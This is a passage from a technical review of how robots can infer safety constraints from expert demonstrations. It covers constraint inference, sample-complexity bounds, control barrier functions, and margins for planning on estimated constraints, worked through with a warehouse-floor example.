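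After the two runs around the block, a learner that assumes a single rectangle declares all 88 cells outside the block safe, including the corner with the cable. Nothing in the data contradicts this, and the robot will drive over the cable on its first job there. If the learner allows for two rectangles, the second could be any unrecorded cell, so only the 20 cells that the two runs visited are guaranteed safe.

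Chou and colleagues prove in general that the learner's guaranteed sets are correct, though possibly small, if it allows for at least as many boxes as the real constraint contains, and that they may be wrong if it allows for fewer. Starting with one box and adding another whenever no constraint fits the data finds only the smallest number that explains the demonstrations so far. The designer has to supply an upper limit on the number of boxes, because part of the constraint may never have affected a demonstration and the data alone therefore can't provide one.

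In one of their experiments, the true obstacle was U-shaped and took three boxes to represent. After the second demonstration, two boxes still explained the data, and the learner marked some safe states as unsafe. The error disappeared after the third demonstration, which the learner could explain only by adding a third box. This error only made the robot more cautious, but the theory doesn't rule out the more dangerous error of marking unsafe states as safe.

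Safety now also depends on the operator acting optimally. Suppose the operator makes the 11-move detour to avoid a puddle, and the real forbidden rectangle is elsewhere, say around column 9, row 9. The learner infers that the rectangle is in the middle of the floor and classifies the real one as safe. A planner confined to recorded cells would not make this mistake, because its safety doesn't depend on why the operator chose a route.

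The learner can still use slightly inefficient demonstrations if the designer can say how inefficient they might be. If a demonstration costs at most 10% more than the best permitted trajectory, the learner should label a trajectory unsafe only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1.1. In the warehouse, the learner can still prove 72 cells safe from the first run as long as the operator's route is less than 57% longer than the best one, because the direct 7-move route alone is enough to locate the rectangle. Beyond that, the learner can prove nothing from the detour. When a person recorded five demonstrations for the robot arm in virtual reality, the learner at first misjudged one of the angles, partly because Chou and colleagues did not know exactly how inefficient the demonstrations were.

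### Demonstrations that are only locally optimal

People rarely find the best route overall, and more often settle on one that no small change would improve. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for this kind of local optimality. At a locally optimal trajectory, the gradient of the cost must be balanced by the gradients of constraints that the trajectory already touches. The method searches for constraint parameters under which every demonstration satisfies these conditions. It doesn't need sampled trajectories, but it does need a differentiable model of the machine.

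The guarantee has the same form and proof, but locally optimal demonstrations are weaker evidence. With unlimited data, they never prove more states unsafe than globally optimal ones do. In one example, two runs around a box-shaped obstacle prove a sizeable area unsafe if they are globally optimal, but nothing if they are only locally optimal, because an obstacle shaped like a thin line would also stop every small improvement. Assuming global optimality anyway would be risky, because if a demonstrator overlooks a shorter permitted route, the learner will label that route unsafe.

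The learner also doesn't have to know the demonstrator's objective exactly. What it can infer depends on which behaviours the possible objectives could explain. Chou and colleagues compare two sets of candidate objectives on the same pair of demonstrations. The first set has 20 unknown parameters, but all its objectives penalise long paths, and the learner recovers the constraint exactly. The second has only two parameters, but they can be negative, so the demonstrator might be trying to make the path as long as possible. That would explain the detours without any obstacle, so the learner can't prove any state safe or unsafe.

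The safety proof no longer holds when demonstrations are not quite locally optimal, because a trajectory's inefficiency has no general relation to how badly it fails the KKT test. The method may still work well. From five imperfect human demonstrations of a robot arm serving drinks, the learner recovered 15 constraint parameters, and its safe and unsafe sets matched the true ones. A planner then found new routes that respected the constraint. If the guaranteed safe set is too small to contain any route, Chou and colleagues suggest at least avoiding the guaranteed unsafe set, but safety then depends on the amount of data.

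### Later methods: better data use, fewer proofs

Corner-to-corner runs in the warehouse provide no evidence about the block, so it makes sense to choose which jobs to demonstrate. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents a learner that automates that choice. The learner represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. It draws several plausible constraints from the model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. It then requests a demonstration with the start and goal placed so that the best path should bend around that point.

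This method recovered constraints more accurately than demonstrations with random starts and goals did, both in simulations of a vehicle and a quadcopter and on a real robot arm. Qiu and colleagues do not prove a theorem on the number of demonstrations. The Gaussian process's probabilities depend on its assumptions, so low uncertainty at a state does not prove that the state is safe.

Zhang and colleagues drop the requirement for a known model of the machine. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, first trains a model of the dynamics on the expert's recordings. It then uses this model to generate trajectories that are close to the demonstrations but would have earned more reward, and treats them as evidence of what is forbidden. Because these trajectories are synthetic, nobody has to carry out or record an unsafe run. A neural network learns the constraint from them and from a second training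 signal, based on the KKT conditions, that favours constraints under which the expert's behaviour looks optimal.

The theory in this work analyses how errors in the learned dynamics affect the recovered constraint when its form is known in advance, but it doesn't establish how many demonstrations make a policy safe. For neural constraints, the evidence comes from simulated robots, on which Zhang and colleagues report more accurate constraints and safer policies than those from earlier methods that learn from fixed data. The weak point is the learned dynamics model. If it wrongly predicts that the machine could have taken a tighter turn, the learner will infer that the expert declined that turn because it was forbidden. The network also learns just one constraint that fits the demonstrations, whereas Chou and colleagues trust only what all such constraints have in common.

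### The set of costs that explain an expert

Sample-size bounds for inferring constraints from optimal behaviour come from two papers by overlapping teams, but the samples they count are not demonstrations. In the first paper, which introduced exploration algorithms for this problem, Yue and colleagues aim to recover the feasible cost set rather than the true cost function. This set contains every cost function that would explain the expert's behaviour with as few prohibitions as possible.

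The definition compares taking some action once and then following the expert with following the expert from the start. Let Vᶜ(s) be the expected future cost from state s if the expert is in control, and Qᶜ(s, a) the expected future cost if the agent takes action a first and the expert then takes over. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the additional reward that this one deviation would bring. A cost function is feasible if it satisfies three conditions:

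- For an action that the expert takes, Qᶜ(s, a) = Vᶜ(s).
- For an action that the expert never takes although A(s, a) > 0, Qᶜ(s, a) > Vᶜ(s). The action would have brought more reward, so it must cost more.
- For an action that the expert never takes and for which A(s, a) ≤ 0, Qᶜ(s, a) ≤ Vᶜ(s). The lower or equal reward already explains why the expert declined it, so there is no need to add a cost.

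Suppose only the cell at column 5, row 5 is forbidden, and the robot must get from the cell just left of it to the cell just right of it. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. The detour around the forbidden cell takes four moves and has a discounted return of 0.9³ = 0.729, while the shortcut through it takes two and has a return of 0.9. Entering the forbidden cell has a reward advantage of 0.171, so every feasible cost function assigns that move a positive cost.

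The conditions apply only if the constraint is hard or the expert is deterministic. If an expert under a cumulative limit chooses at random, one of its actions may use up more of the limit than the average and another less, and its behaviour alone doesn't show how much each action uses.

The learner estimates the set of feasible cost functions from data, and its error is the distance between the estimated set and the true one. Every feasible cost function must have an estimated one close to it, so that the estimate leaves nothing out, and every estimated cost function must have a feasible one close to it, so that the estimate includes nothing far-fetched. Two cost functions are close if their predictions of expected total cost differ by at most ε for policies that are optimal under either one. The guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that the estimate is this accurate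 with high probability.

### How many samples, and why so many

In the second paper, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare constraint inference with a simpler alternative called reward correction. Instead of a separate cost and limit, reward correction learns one term that, when added to the known reward, makes the expert's behaviour optimal. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sufficient numbers of samples are:

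| Method | Samples |
|---|---|
| Constraint inference | γ²σ²\|S\|\|A\| / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |
| Reward correction | 4γ²R²\|S\|\|A\| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |

R is the largest reward per step, and σ is

σ = √3 γC [ R(3 + γ)/A_min + 1 − γ ],

where C is the largest cost per step and A_min is the smallest nonzero size of any reward advantage, positive or negative.

The two bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. This factor arises because constraint inference has to determine whether a declined action would have brought more reward. This requires estimating the total future reward, and small errors in the transition probabilities build up in that estimate over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The error in the cost is therefore larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Because error falls only with the square root of the number of samples, the learner needs 1/(1 − γ)² times as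 many samples to compensate.

The bigger difference is often in σ, which grows as A_min shrinks. The cost that the learner assigns to a forbidden action is its reward advantage multiplied by a weight. If the advantage is tiny, the weight must be large to represent a serious cost, and a large weight also magnifies the estimation error. So it takes a lot of data to distinguish a shortcut that saves almost nothing from a route that is slightly worse.

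On a 10 × 10 floor with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in one corner and γ = 0.9, waiting for one step in the opposite corner has the smallest advantage, with a magnitude of only 0.017. With five actions, R = C = 1 and ε = 0.5 (5% of the highest possible total cost), the bound is about 65 million samples for reward correction and on the order of 10¹⁴ for constraint inference. The horizon factor accounts for a factor of only 100 in that more than millionfold gap, and σ accounts for the rest. On a 20 × 20 floor, the smallest advantage shrinks to 0.002 and the bound for constraint inference grows about 270-fold, with only a factor of 4 coming from the larger number of cells. The bound depends on the smallest advantage anywhere on the floor, even though waiting in a corner has nothing to do with the forbidden area.

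Both figures are upper bounds, so their ratio doesn't prove that constraint inference needs more data. A proof would require a lower bound, which the first paper lists as future work. Yue and colleagues note, though, that the ranking agrees with earlier experiments. They also find that a correction learned in one environment may fail to keep the agent safe in another.

### Samples are not demonstrations, and a feasible cost is not a safe one

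Each sample in these bounds is a query. The learner selects a state and an action, a simulator returns the next state, and the expert shows what it would do in that state. In the comparison with reward correction, the learner spreads these queries uniformly over all state-action pairs. A recorded run cannot replace them, because it contains only the states the expert visits and the actions it takes there, while the conditions for a feasible cost also concern the actions it declines, in every state. The bound therefore does not give a number N of demonstrations.

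Even with unlimited samples, a policy planned on a feasible cost function can be unsafe. In the original warehouse problem, a robot travelling from corner to corner can cross the block's top-left cell, entering from the left and leaving upwards. This route takes 18 moves, the same as the operator's, so the reward advantage of entering the cell is zero. By the third condition, every feasible cost function therefore assigns the move zero cost. A policy planned on such a function may enter the cell, even on the operator's own job. Yue and colleagues say informally that an equally rewarding route the expert never takes must be a violation, but their formal conditions do not penalise it.

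The size of the cost is also a problem. Under a hard constraint, any positive cost for the forbidden shortcut is feasible, even 0.001. If the planner tolerates a total cost of 0.01, as software often does for numerical reasons, it will take the shortcut in every episode. An algorithm can therefore recover the feasible set perfectly without giving the designer a safe policy. To get one, the designer would have to plan against every cost function in that set, including those that forbid more than the expert's behaviour requires.

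### Choosing where to explore

A simulator can be queried at any state, but a physical robot has to travel to a state to sample it. The first paper's two algorithms determine where the robot should go. BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction) calculates an error margin for the cost of every state-action pair. The margin shrinks with more visits to the pair. BEAR then treats this margin as a reward, finds a policy that maximizes it, follows that policy for a few episodes, and repeats until the largest margin is small enough. Its sample bound has the same order as the one for uniform queries.

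BEAR explores states that no sensible policy would visit. PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration) therefore explores only with policies that could still be optimal, those whose estimated reward is close to the best and whose estimated cost is not far above the lowest. Its bound is the smaller of BEAR's bound and a second expression, which falls as the limit ξ gets tighter and as the cost difference between good and bad actions grows. As printed, the second expression divides by the smallest cost advantage over all state-action pairs. A deterministic optimal policy's own actions have zero advantage, so in that case the expression gives no improvement over BEAR's bound. The intended divisor is presumably the smallest nonzero advantage.

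Yue and colleagues compared both algorithms with four standard exploration strategies on four small grids where 5% of moves were random. All six eventually came close to the expert's rewards and costs, and PCSE needed the fewest samples. On two of the grids, the inferred constraint never fully matched the true one, however long training lasted. The missing parts were forbidden cells that, like the charging cable, did not affect the expert's best route. PCSE also worked in a maze with continuous positions, which the theory does not cover.

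Neither algorithm guarantees safety during exploration, because the robot is still learning the rule while it collects samples and may break it. That is acceptable in a simulator but not around people.

### What several tasks add

If the operator avoids a cell on one job but drives through it on another, the cell can't be forbidden. A new job can also bring the operator up against a part of the constraint that earlier jobs never touched. Kim and colleagues search for a constraint shared across tasks to remove false prohibitions, because a constraint inferred from one task tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. They tested the method on simulated control problems.

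How many tasks are enough depends on how often a random task runs into the constraint. Suppose each job on the 10 × 10 floor has a random start and a random goal, both permitted, and the operator always takes a shortest permitted route. The forbidden area shows up only if it forces a detour:

| Forbidden area | Jobs that need a detour | Jobs for a 95% chance of at least one detour |
|---|---|---|
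| the 4 × 3 block | 7.1% | 41 |
| one cell, column 5, row 5 | 0.8% | 362 |
| one cell, column 5, row 1 | 0.4% | 726 |
| one corner cell | 0% | no number is enough |

In general, if there are M obstacles and a random job reveals each one with probability at least p, the coverage formula gives ln(M/δ)/p jobs. As with rarely visited states, the designer can't get p from the demonstrations.

Chou and colleagues give no bound on the number of tasks their methods need, and the sample counts from Yue and colleagues apply to a single expert in a single environment. Lindner and colleagues' theorem does bound the number of tasks, since each of its k demonstrated policies may serve a different task. But the theorem applies to limits on total cost and concerns only how much reward the robot loses, whereas a robot that avoids only what past detours have revealed needs more tasks in order to be safe.

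## Continuous state spaces: how closely the data must be spaced

A real robot can be anywhere on the warehouse floor, at any heading and speed, so it will almost never be in exactly a recorded state. A finite number of demonstrations can't cover every possible state individually. But a sample can be used to prove whether nearby states are safe if the function that separates safe states from unsafe ones can't change too fast between them.

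A function h has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Suppose h is at least zero only where the robot is safe, and h(xᵢ) ≥ m at a sampled state xᵢ. For any state x within a distance of m/L,

h(x) ≥ h(xᵢ) − L·‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ m − L·(m/L) = 0.

If every state in a region lies within m/L of such a sample, the whole region is safe. Mathematicians call these samples an ε-net. We write the distance ε as r here to avoid confusion with the ε that denotes tolerated error in a PAC guarantee.

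For example, let h be the robot's clearance, the distance to the nearest forbidden point. Moving 10 cm changes the clearance by at most 10 cm, so L = 1. If a supervisor measures a clearance of half a metre at one position, every position within half a metre of it is permitted.

### When a permitted position is already too late

A robot that drives towards the forbidden block at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1 metre away, its position is still permitted, but it can no longer avoid the block. A control barrier function accounts for this. It is a function h of the full state, including speed, with two properties:

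- The region where h ≥ 0 contains no forbidden state.
- In every state of that region, the robot has some control for which the rate of change ḣ is at least −κh, where κ is a positive constant.

For the braking robot, h = (distance to the block) − v²/2 works. At 3 metres and 2 m/s, h = 1. With κ = 1, h may then fall by at most 1 per second, so the robot must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. At 2 metres and the same speed, h = 0 and the robot must brake fully. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

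The robot can still pursue any goal. At each moment, a filter checks whether the planned control satisfies the condition on ḣ and, if it doesn't, makes the smallest change needed to satisfy it. Unlike the guarantees for imitation, this one therefore doesn't require the robot to visit states in the same proportions as the operator did.

### Fitting a barrier to demonstrations

A designer who knows where the block is can write down h by hand. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, instead fit h to recorded states and the controls that the expert chose in them. They assume exact equations of motion. The method has four steps:

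1. Draw a ball of radius r around every recorded state. The balls together form a region D.
2. Surround D with a thin layer, fill the layer with closely spaced points, and treat them as unsafe. A computer generates these points, so nobody has to visit them.
3. Fit a smooth function h that satisfies three constraints with a margin. At recorded states well inside D, h is at least m₁. At the points in the layer, h is at most −m₂. At every recorded state, ḣ + κh is at least m₃ under the expert's own control.
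4. Calculate how fast h and ḣ + κh can change, and check whether the samples are close enough together. If they aren't, adjust the margins and fit again.

With L for the Lipschitz constant of h, L′ for that of ḣ + κh, and r′ for the spacing in the layer, the conditions in step 4 are

r ≤ m₁/L, r′ < m₂/L and r ≤ m₃/L′.

Each condition follows from the derivation above. The m₁ condition makes h at least zero around the inner recorded states, so the certified region isn't empty. The m₂ condition makes h negative throughout the layer, which confines the certified region to D. The m₃ condition ensures that the control recorded at the nearest sample also works for the states between samples. When all three conditions hold and D contains no forbidden state, the robot can stay in the certified region indefinitely.

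This guarantee has no δ and no minimum N. Fewer demonstrations make D smaller, and if there are too few, no function passes the checks. A designer who refuses to run the robot without a valid certificate therefore needs data only to make the robot useful. But the learner forbids everything in the layer, even though much of it may be safe.

The demonstrations also have to contain the right manoeuvres. Robey and colleagues advise experts to demonstrate moving away from danger, because this makes ḣ large, which allows a wider margin without a steeper h.

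All three conditions were checked in a two-dimensional example. The spacing was about 0.017 for the recorded states and 0.033 in the layer, and the margins were 0.1 for the inner states, 0.3 for the layer and 0.01 for the motion. With these values, h could change by up to 6 per unit of distance near the inner states and 9 in the layer, but ḣ + κh could change by only 0.6, so the condition on the motion was by far the strictest. The certified region was a ring with about half the area of D, while the true safe set extended far beyond both.

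The check used the slope at each sample, but the conditions require the steepest slope anywhere in the surrounding ball, so the check isn't quite a proof. The difference may not matter here, because the balls were small and the function was smooth.

The basic method treats the edge of the hole in the ring as unsafe. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that leaves out these artificial unsafe points if the hole is known to be safe and every way out of it leads through the certified ring. On the warehouse floor, an operator who circles the block also leaves a hole in the data, but people work there, so it can't be assumed safe.

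### Ten thousand samples or a trillion

The number of samples depends mostly on how many numbers describe a state. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate, one sample anywhere in each cube of side r puts every state within r of a sample. A region of width W in each of d dimensions contains (W/r)^d such cubes. For W = 10 and r = 0.1, this gives:

| Dimensions | Samples |
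|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁶ |
| 6 | 10¹² |

Recording the last of these counts would take almost 32 years, even at one useful new state per millisecond. If the samples fall at random instead of one per cube, about 31 times as many are needed for 95% confidence, by the coverage formula for finite state spaces. The count for obstacles of a known minimum width grew with dimension in the same way.

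Robey and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth but reply that, in practice, demonstrations let the learner concentrate on the small part of the state space that belongs to desirable behaviour. If that region is 1 unit wide instead of 10, six dimensions require a million samples instead of a trillion, but each additional dimension still multiplies the count by ten.

The method can't certify demonstrations that follow a single thin path. If it could, the exponent would disappear, because 100 samples cover a path 10 units long. The condition with m₁ requires h to be at least zero everywhere within r of an inner recorded state, while the layer requires h to be negative at the edge of D. On a single path, the edge of D is exactly r from each recorded state, so the two requirements contradict each other. An inner state therefore needs recorded neighbours on every side, in every dimension,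 including speed and heading.

The thinnest tube that could work is three samples thick. In six dimensions, it needs 100 × 3⁵, or 24,300, samples along the 10-unit path. A tube 1 unit thick, which would give the robot some room to manoeuvre, needs 100 × 10⁵, or ten million. So the reply holds for robots that repeat narrow routines, but much less for robots that need to use the whole floor.

Robey and colleagues also tried a six-dimensional example, in which the state was the positions and headings of two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. The demonstrations came from an automatic controller started in 400 random states and, in a second version, from people steering both aircraft in a browser game. Both learned functions kept the aircraft separated in tests from every starting position tried. However, the paper verifies its conditions only for the two-dimensional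 example. The unsafe samples for the aircraft also came from the known minimum distance, so the learner had to work out how to satisfy the constraint but didn't have to infer the constraint itself.

### Errors in the model and the measurements

Outside simulations, designers rarely know the exact equations of motion or the exact state. If they can bound the errors, *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) lets them use estimates of both.

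If the real motion can differ from the model by up to Δ, then ḣ can differ from its predicted value by up to Δ times the slope of h. The learner subtracts that amount before checking the condition on ḣ. It also subtracts a similar amount for measurement error.

Measurement error also makes the data effectively sparser. If a camera's estimate of the state can be off by up to Δₓ, a state that seems to be within r of a recording may be as far as r + Δₓ away. More demonstrations reduce r but not Δₓ. If the margin is too small to cover Δₓ alone, no number of demonstrations will produce a certificate, and the designer needs a better sensor or a function that changes more slowly.

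The extended method also finds the unsafe layer differently, by choosing it from the recorded states. For each state, it lists the k nearest others. States at the edge of the data appear on few of these lists, so the method labels the states that appear least often as unsafe. This avoids filling a high-dimensional layer with artificial points, but it means labeling some states as unsafe even though the expert showed them to be safe.

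Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car had to stay in its lane. The state consisted of the car's speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the distance from the lane's reference path and the error in heading. An automatic controller with access to the exact state provided demonstrations of a left turn. The learner labelled 40% of the recorded states as boundary points, and Lindemann and colleagues set the bounds on model error to 0.1. One of the test runs on a course outside the training data ended in a collision.

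In a second version, a neural network used dashboard images to estimate the car's distance from the reference path, with an assumed error of at most 0.1. The car then performed worse relative to the expert, which still had perfect information. With m₃ = 0.01 and an error of 0.1, the condition is severely restrictive, since it lets ḣ + κh change by no more than 0.1 per unit of distance even with perfect coverage. Lindemann and colleagues report no check of this condition for CARLA. Their algorithm accepts a function that meets the conditions "satisfactorily", since meeting all of them may be impossible in practice. The experiment is therefore evidence about how well the car drives with the learned functions, and the collision doesn't contradict the theorem.

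Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, used the 2021 method as a baseline on four other simulated tasks:

| Task | Dimensions | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot passing an obstacle | 2 | 0% | 9.8% |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 5% | 95% |
| Car at a fixed speed | 3 | 69.3% | 6.4% |
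| Quadrotor | 6 | 75% | 0% |

The tasks differ in more than dimension, but the quadrotor's data were certainly sparse. Its 60 demonstrations of at most 300 steps each contain no more than 18,000 states, about as many as a six-dimensional grid with five points along each axis. Even in two dimensions, the method mislabelled states near the pendulum's target as boundary points.

Yang and Sibai's own method needs a controller that pursues the goal and ignores safety. If this controller would visit a state that the expert avoids, the method treats that state as unsafe, much like a shortcut that an optimal expert declines. Collision rates fell to 1.8% for the car and 17.1% for the quadrotor, but the method has no formal guarantee. When they trained the same kind of function on simulated runs with correct labels for safe and unsafe states, the quadrotor collided in 1.5% of runs. Most of the remaining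 collisions therefore seem to come from errors in the inferred constraint.

### Sampling densely only near the boundary

Uniform spacing is wasteful, because a state deep inside the safe region has a lot of room for error. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, work out how much sparser the samples can be there. They start from a candidate h and a fixed controller, and time advances in steps. (Their h has the opposite sign, but the argument is the same.)

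Let F be the Lipschitz constant of the motion, so that two states a distance r apart are at most F·r apart one step later. If h = v one step after a sampled state, then h is at least v − L·F·r one step after any state within r of it. All these states therefore stay in the safe region if r ≤ v/(L·F). Suppose that at each sample, h retains at least a fraction b of its value plus a margin m. The spacing can then be

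r = (m + b·h)/(L·F),

where h is its smallest value in the part of the region being sampled. With L = F = 1, m = 0.1 and b = 0.5, that is 0.1 at the boundary but 1.1 where h = 2.

The saving shrinks in high dimensions because a larger share of the volume is near the boundary. In a square 10 units wide, only 396 of the 10,000 cells of side 0.1 touch the edge. In the six-dimensional version, about 114 billion of the trillion cells do. Even if the interior needed no samples, the total would fall only by a factor of about nine.

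Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, let the learner choose where to sample densely while it searches for the function:

1. Sample some states and controls, and record where each leads one step later.
2. Connect the sampled states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and make the barrier function linear on each.
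3. Impose the barrier condition at the corners of each triangle, with an error term that equals the function's maximum slope times F times the triangle's diameter.
4. If the condition fails somewhere, or the boundary of the safe region is too coarse, split the triangles there and sample again.

The error term guarantees that the condition holds inside the triangle as well as at its corners. Triangles can be large where the condition holds by a wide margin, so the samples don't have to be equally dense everywhere.

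The error term also excludes some safe regions. From any state on the boundary, the robot must move strictly inwards at the next step, so the method can't certify a region where the robot can at best move along the edge. Connecting the samples becomes hard beyond about six dimensions, although Strong and colleagues cite newer algorithms that reach 17.

The experiments covered only two dimensions. A uniform grid of 441 samples was enough for one system. A nonlinear system took 10,201 samples at a spacing of 0.02, and the same grid in six dimensions would have about a trillion. Strong and colleagues also tried adaptive sampling on the first system and used 453 samples, so that test doesn't show that adaptive sampling needs fewer samples than a uniform grid.

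The method also needs a different kind of data, with samples from the whole permitted region, including states from which the system is about to leave it. A careful expert avoids such states, so the data would have to come from a simulator or a test track. The designer must already know which states are permitted.

### What the designer must already know

The method of Robey and colleagues also depends on knowing where the forbidden states are, because it assumes that every ball in D lies inside the true safe set. A smooth h doesn't establish this, because L limits how fast h changes but doesn't limit where the forbidden parts of the floor can be. Suppose r is 10 cm, two recorded positions are 15 cm apart, and a forbidden spot 5 cm wide lies halfway between them. The spot is inside D, and h can pass every check while being positive there.

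If nobody can tell the learner where the forbidden states are, it has to rely on an assumption about the operator instead. It would be enough to assume that the operator always stays more than r away from any forbidden state. This is plausible when r is 10 cm of floor, but harder to justify for speed, since a good driver may drive right at the speed limit.

The required spacing depends just as much on the constants. In the braking example, h changes by at most 3 when distance and speed each change by at most 1, as long as the speed stays below 2 m/s. A margin of 0.3 then allows a spacing of 0.1. If the true constant were 6 instead of 3, h could fall to 0.3 − 6 × 0.1 = −0.3 between samples, and the certificate would be void even though every sample passed. Correcting the error requires halving the spacing, which takes 4 times as many samples in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

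Estimating a constant from the steepest change between samples doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate can miss a narrow dip between two samples, which makes it too low, and it can never be too high. For a neural network, multiplying the norms of its weight matrices gives a valid upper bound on L, but usually a very loose one, and calculating L exactly is intractable in general. L′ depends on how fast the network's slope changes, and Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound that except by sampling after training. A loose bound is safe but requires more samples. In six dimensions, overestimating the constant tenfold multiplies the number of samples by a million.

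Some machines have no finite Lipschitz constant. When a robot drives onto a wet patch, its braking power drops suddenly at the edge, however small the step across it. The designer has to include the patch in the model or assume the weaker braking everywhere. Otherwise, a robot correctly certified as safe on a dry floor may still slide into an obstacle on a wet one.

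## Planning on an estimated constraint and moving to a new environment

Even if the floor never changes, an estimated constraint that is accurate where the operators drive can lead to an unsafe plan. The robot plans its own routes to maximize reward, and these may cross areas where the demonstrations didn't test the constraint.

Suppose only the cell at column 5, row 5 is forbidden, and the task is always to get from column 2, row 5 to column 9, row 5. The direct route through the forbidden cell takes 7 moves, and the shortest permitted route takes 9. The operators take the detour, but in one run out of 100 an operator in a hurry drives straight through. The learner classifies every cell correctly except this one, which it marks as permitted because the recordings include a run through it.

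A low average error in the inferred constraint gives little protection when the planner searches for shortcuts. On new runs by the same operators, the constraint is wrong in only 1% of cases. But the robot gets a higher reward for arriving sooner, so in every episode it takes the 7-move route, which breaks the rule.

### How much the error can grow

Let d_E(s, a) be the average number of times per run that the operators use a state-action pair, and d_π(s, a) the same number for the robot's plan. These are the occupancy measures of the two policies, without discounting. Let W be the set of wrongly allowed pairs, and suppose the operators use pairs in W ε times per run on average. The robot uses only pairs that the inferred constraint allows, so it can break the rule only in W. Its expected number of violations is

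Σ d_π = Σ (d_π / d_E) · d_E ≤ C · Σ d_E = Cε, with all sums over W,

where C is the largest ratio d_π/d_E among the pairs in the plan. The probability of any violation in an episode is no greater than this. In the example, the robot enters the forbidden cell once per episode and the operators 0.01 times, so C = 100 and Cε = 1. The bound is exact in this case.

Theorists call C the concentrability coefficient. Early analyses of learning from fixed data required a bounded ratio for every possible policy, as *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian* (2022) recounts. Many newer analyses require it only for the best policy, but a robot whose future jobs are unknown still needs the older, stronger condition. If a robot works in the side aisle that operators enter in one run out of 1,000, C is 1,000.

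The ratio also affects how much data the learner needs to perform well. If it is large, the best policy uses state-action pairs that rarely appear in the data, so *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) assumes a known upper bound on the ratio. Without constraints, the number of samples sufficient to learn a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to C, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data.

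*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can compute this coefficient exactly from data, because its definition involves the unknown optimal policy. A safety check avoids that problem because it concerns the policy the robot is about to run, and a model of the environment gives that policy's occupancy. Only d_E has to be estimated from the recordings, but the estimate can be rough. If a pair appears in 5 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is 1.6% to 11.3%, so the real ratio may be three times the estimated one.

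If the operators never break the rule, ε = 0 for any inferred constraint, and the bound guarantees that any plan with a finite C is safe. Any plan that enters a forbidden cell has an infinite C, so the bound guarantees nothing about it. A planner confined to the closure needs no density ratio, because the closure contains no wrongly allowed states.

### Keeping the plan where the data are

The planner can control C by adding the constraint d_π(s, a) ≤ C · d_E(s, a) for every pair and looking for the best policy that satisfies them all. Planning in a CMDP is already a linear programme in the occupancy measure, and the added constraints are linear too, so an ordinary solver can handle them. With ε = 0.01 and C = 5, the robot breaks the rule in at most 5% of its episodes. In the example the figure would be exactly 5%, because the robot earns the most reward by taking the shortcut as often as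 the cap permits.

A threshold works better in small environments. Operators use all the wrongly allowed pairs combined only ε times per run, so they use each one at most ε times. If the planner forbids every pair that operators use less often than some threshold above ε, it forbids all the wrongly allowed ones. With a threshold of 2%, the robot takes the 9-move detour every time, but it also can't use any safe cell that operators rarely visit.

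On a large floor, this loss makes the threshold useless. If a run's 20 steps are spread evenly over 10,000 states, it has a 0.2% chance of visiting any given state, so a 2% threshold would forbid all of them. In a continuous space, the probability of any single state is usually zero. The planner must then cap the ratio of densities, which leaves a risk of Cε.

### A margin for limits on total cost

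When the constraint limits the expected total cost, the planner can compensate for its errors by aiming below the limit. Let c be the true cost per step, between 0 and 1, and P the true transition probabilities. The planner has only estimates ĉ and P̂. Its prediction for a policy's total cost can be too low for two reasons:

1. The transitions are wrong. Suppose the model misstates the probability of any set of next states by at most κ. At each step, reality then departs from the model with probability at most κ, and the remaining cost can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). Adding this up with discounting gives an error of at most e_P = γκ/(1 − γ)².
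2. The costs are wrong. Suppose ĉ is off by η per step on average over the demonstrations, weighted by discounted occupancy. If the planner caps the ratio of its predicted occupancy to the operators' at C, the error in the total is at most e_c = Cη/(1 − γ).

The true cost is therefore at most the predicted cost plus e_c + e_P. If the planner requires

predicted cost ≤ ξ − e_c − e_P,

the true cost stays within the limit ξ. If the two error bounds can fail, their failure probabilities add up.

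In the warehouse, the limit on total cost is 4 and γ = 0.95. If η = 0.005 and C = 4, then e_c = 4 × 0.005 × 20 = 0.4. If κ = 0.001, then e_P = 0.95 × 0.001 × 400 = 0.38. The margin is their sum, 0.78, so the planner must keep the predicted cost at or below 3.22.

A model this accurate takes a lot of data. With 100 states, 5 actions and at most 3 successors per action, a standard concentration bound gives about 5.6 million samples of each state-action pair for κ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. A simulator might provide them, but they would reduce only e_P. The inferred cost comes from people's behaviour, so more simulation would leave the 0.4 unchanged.

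### Why the margin needs slack

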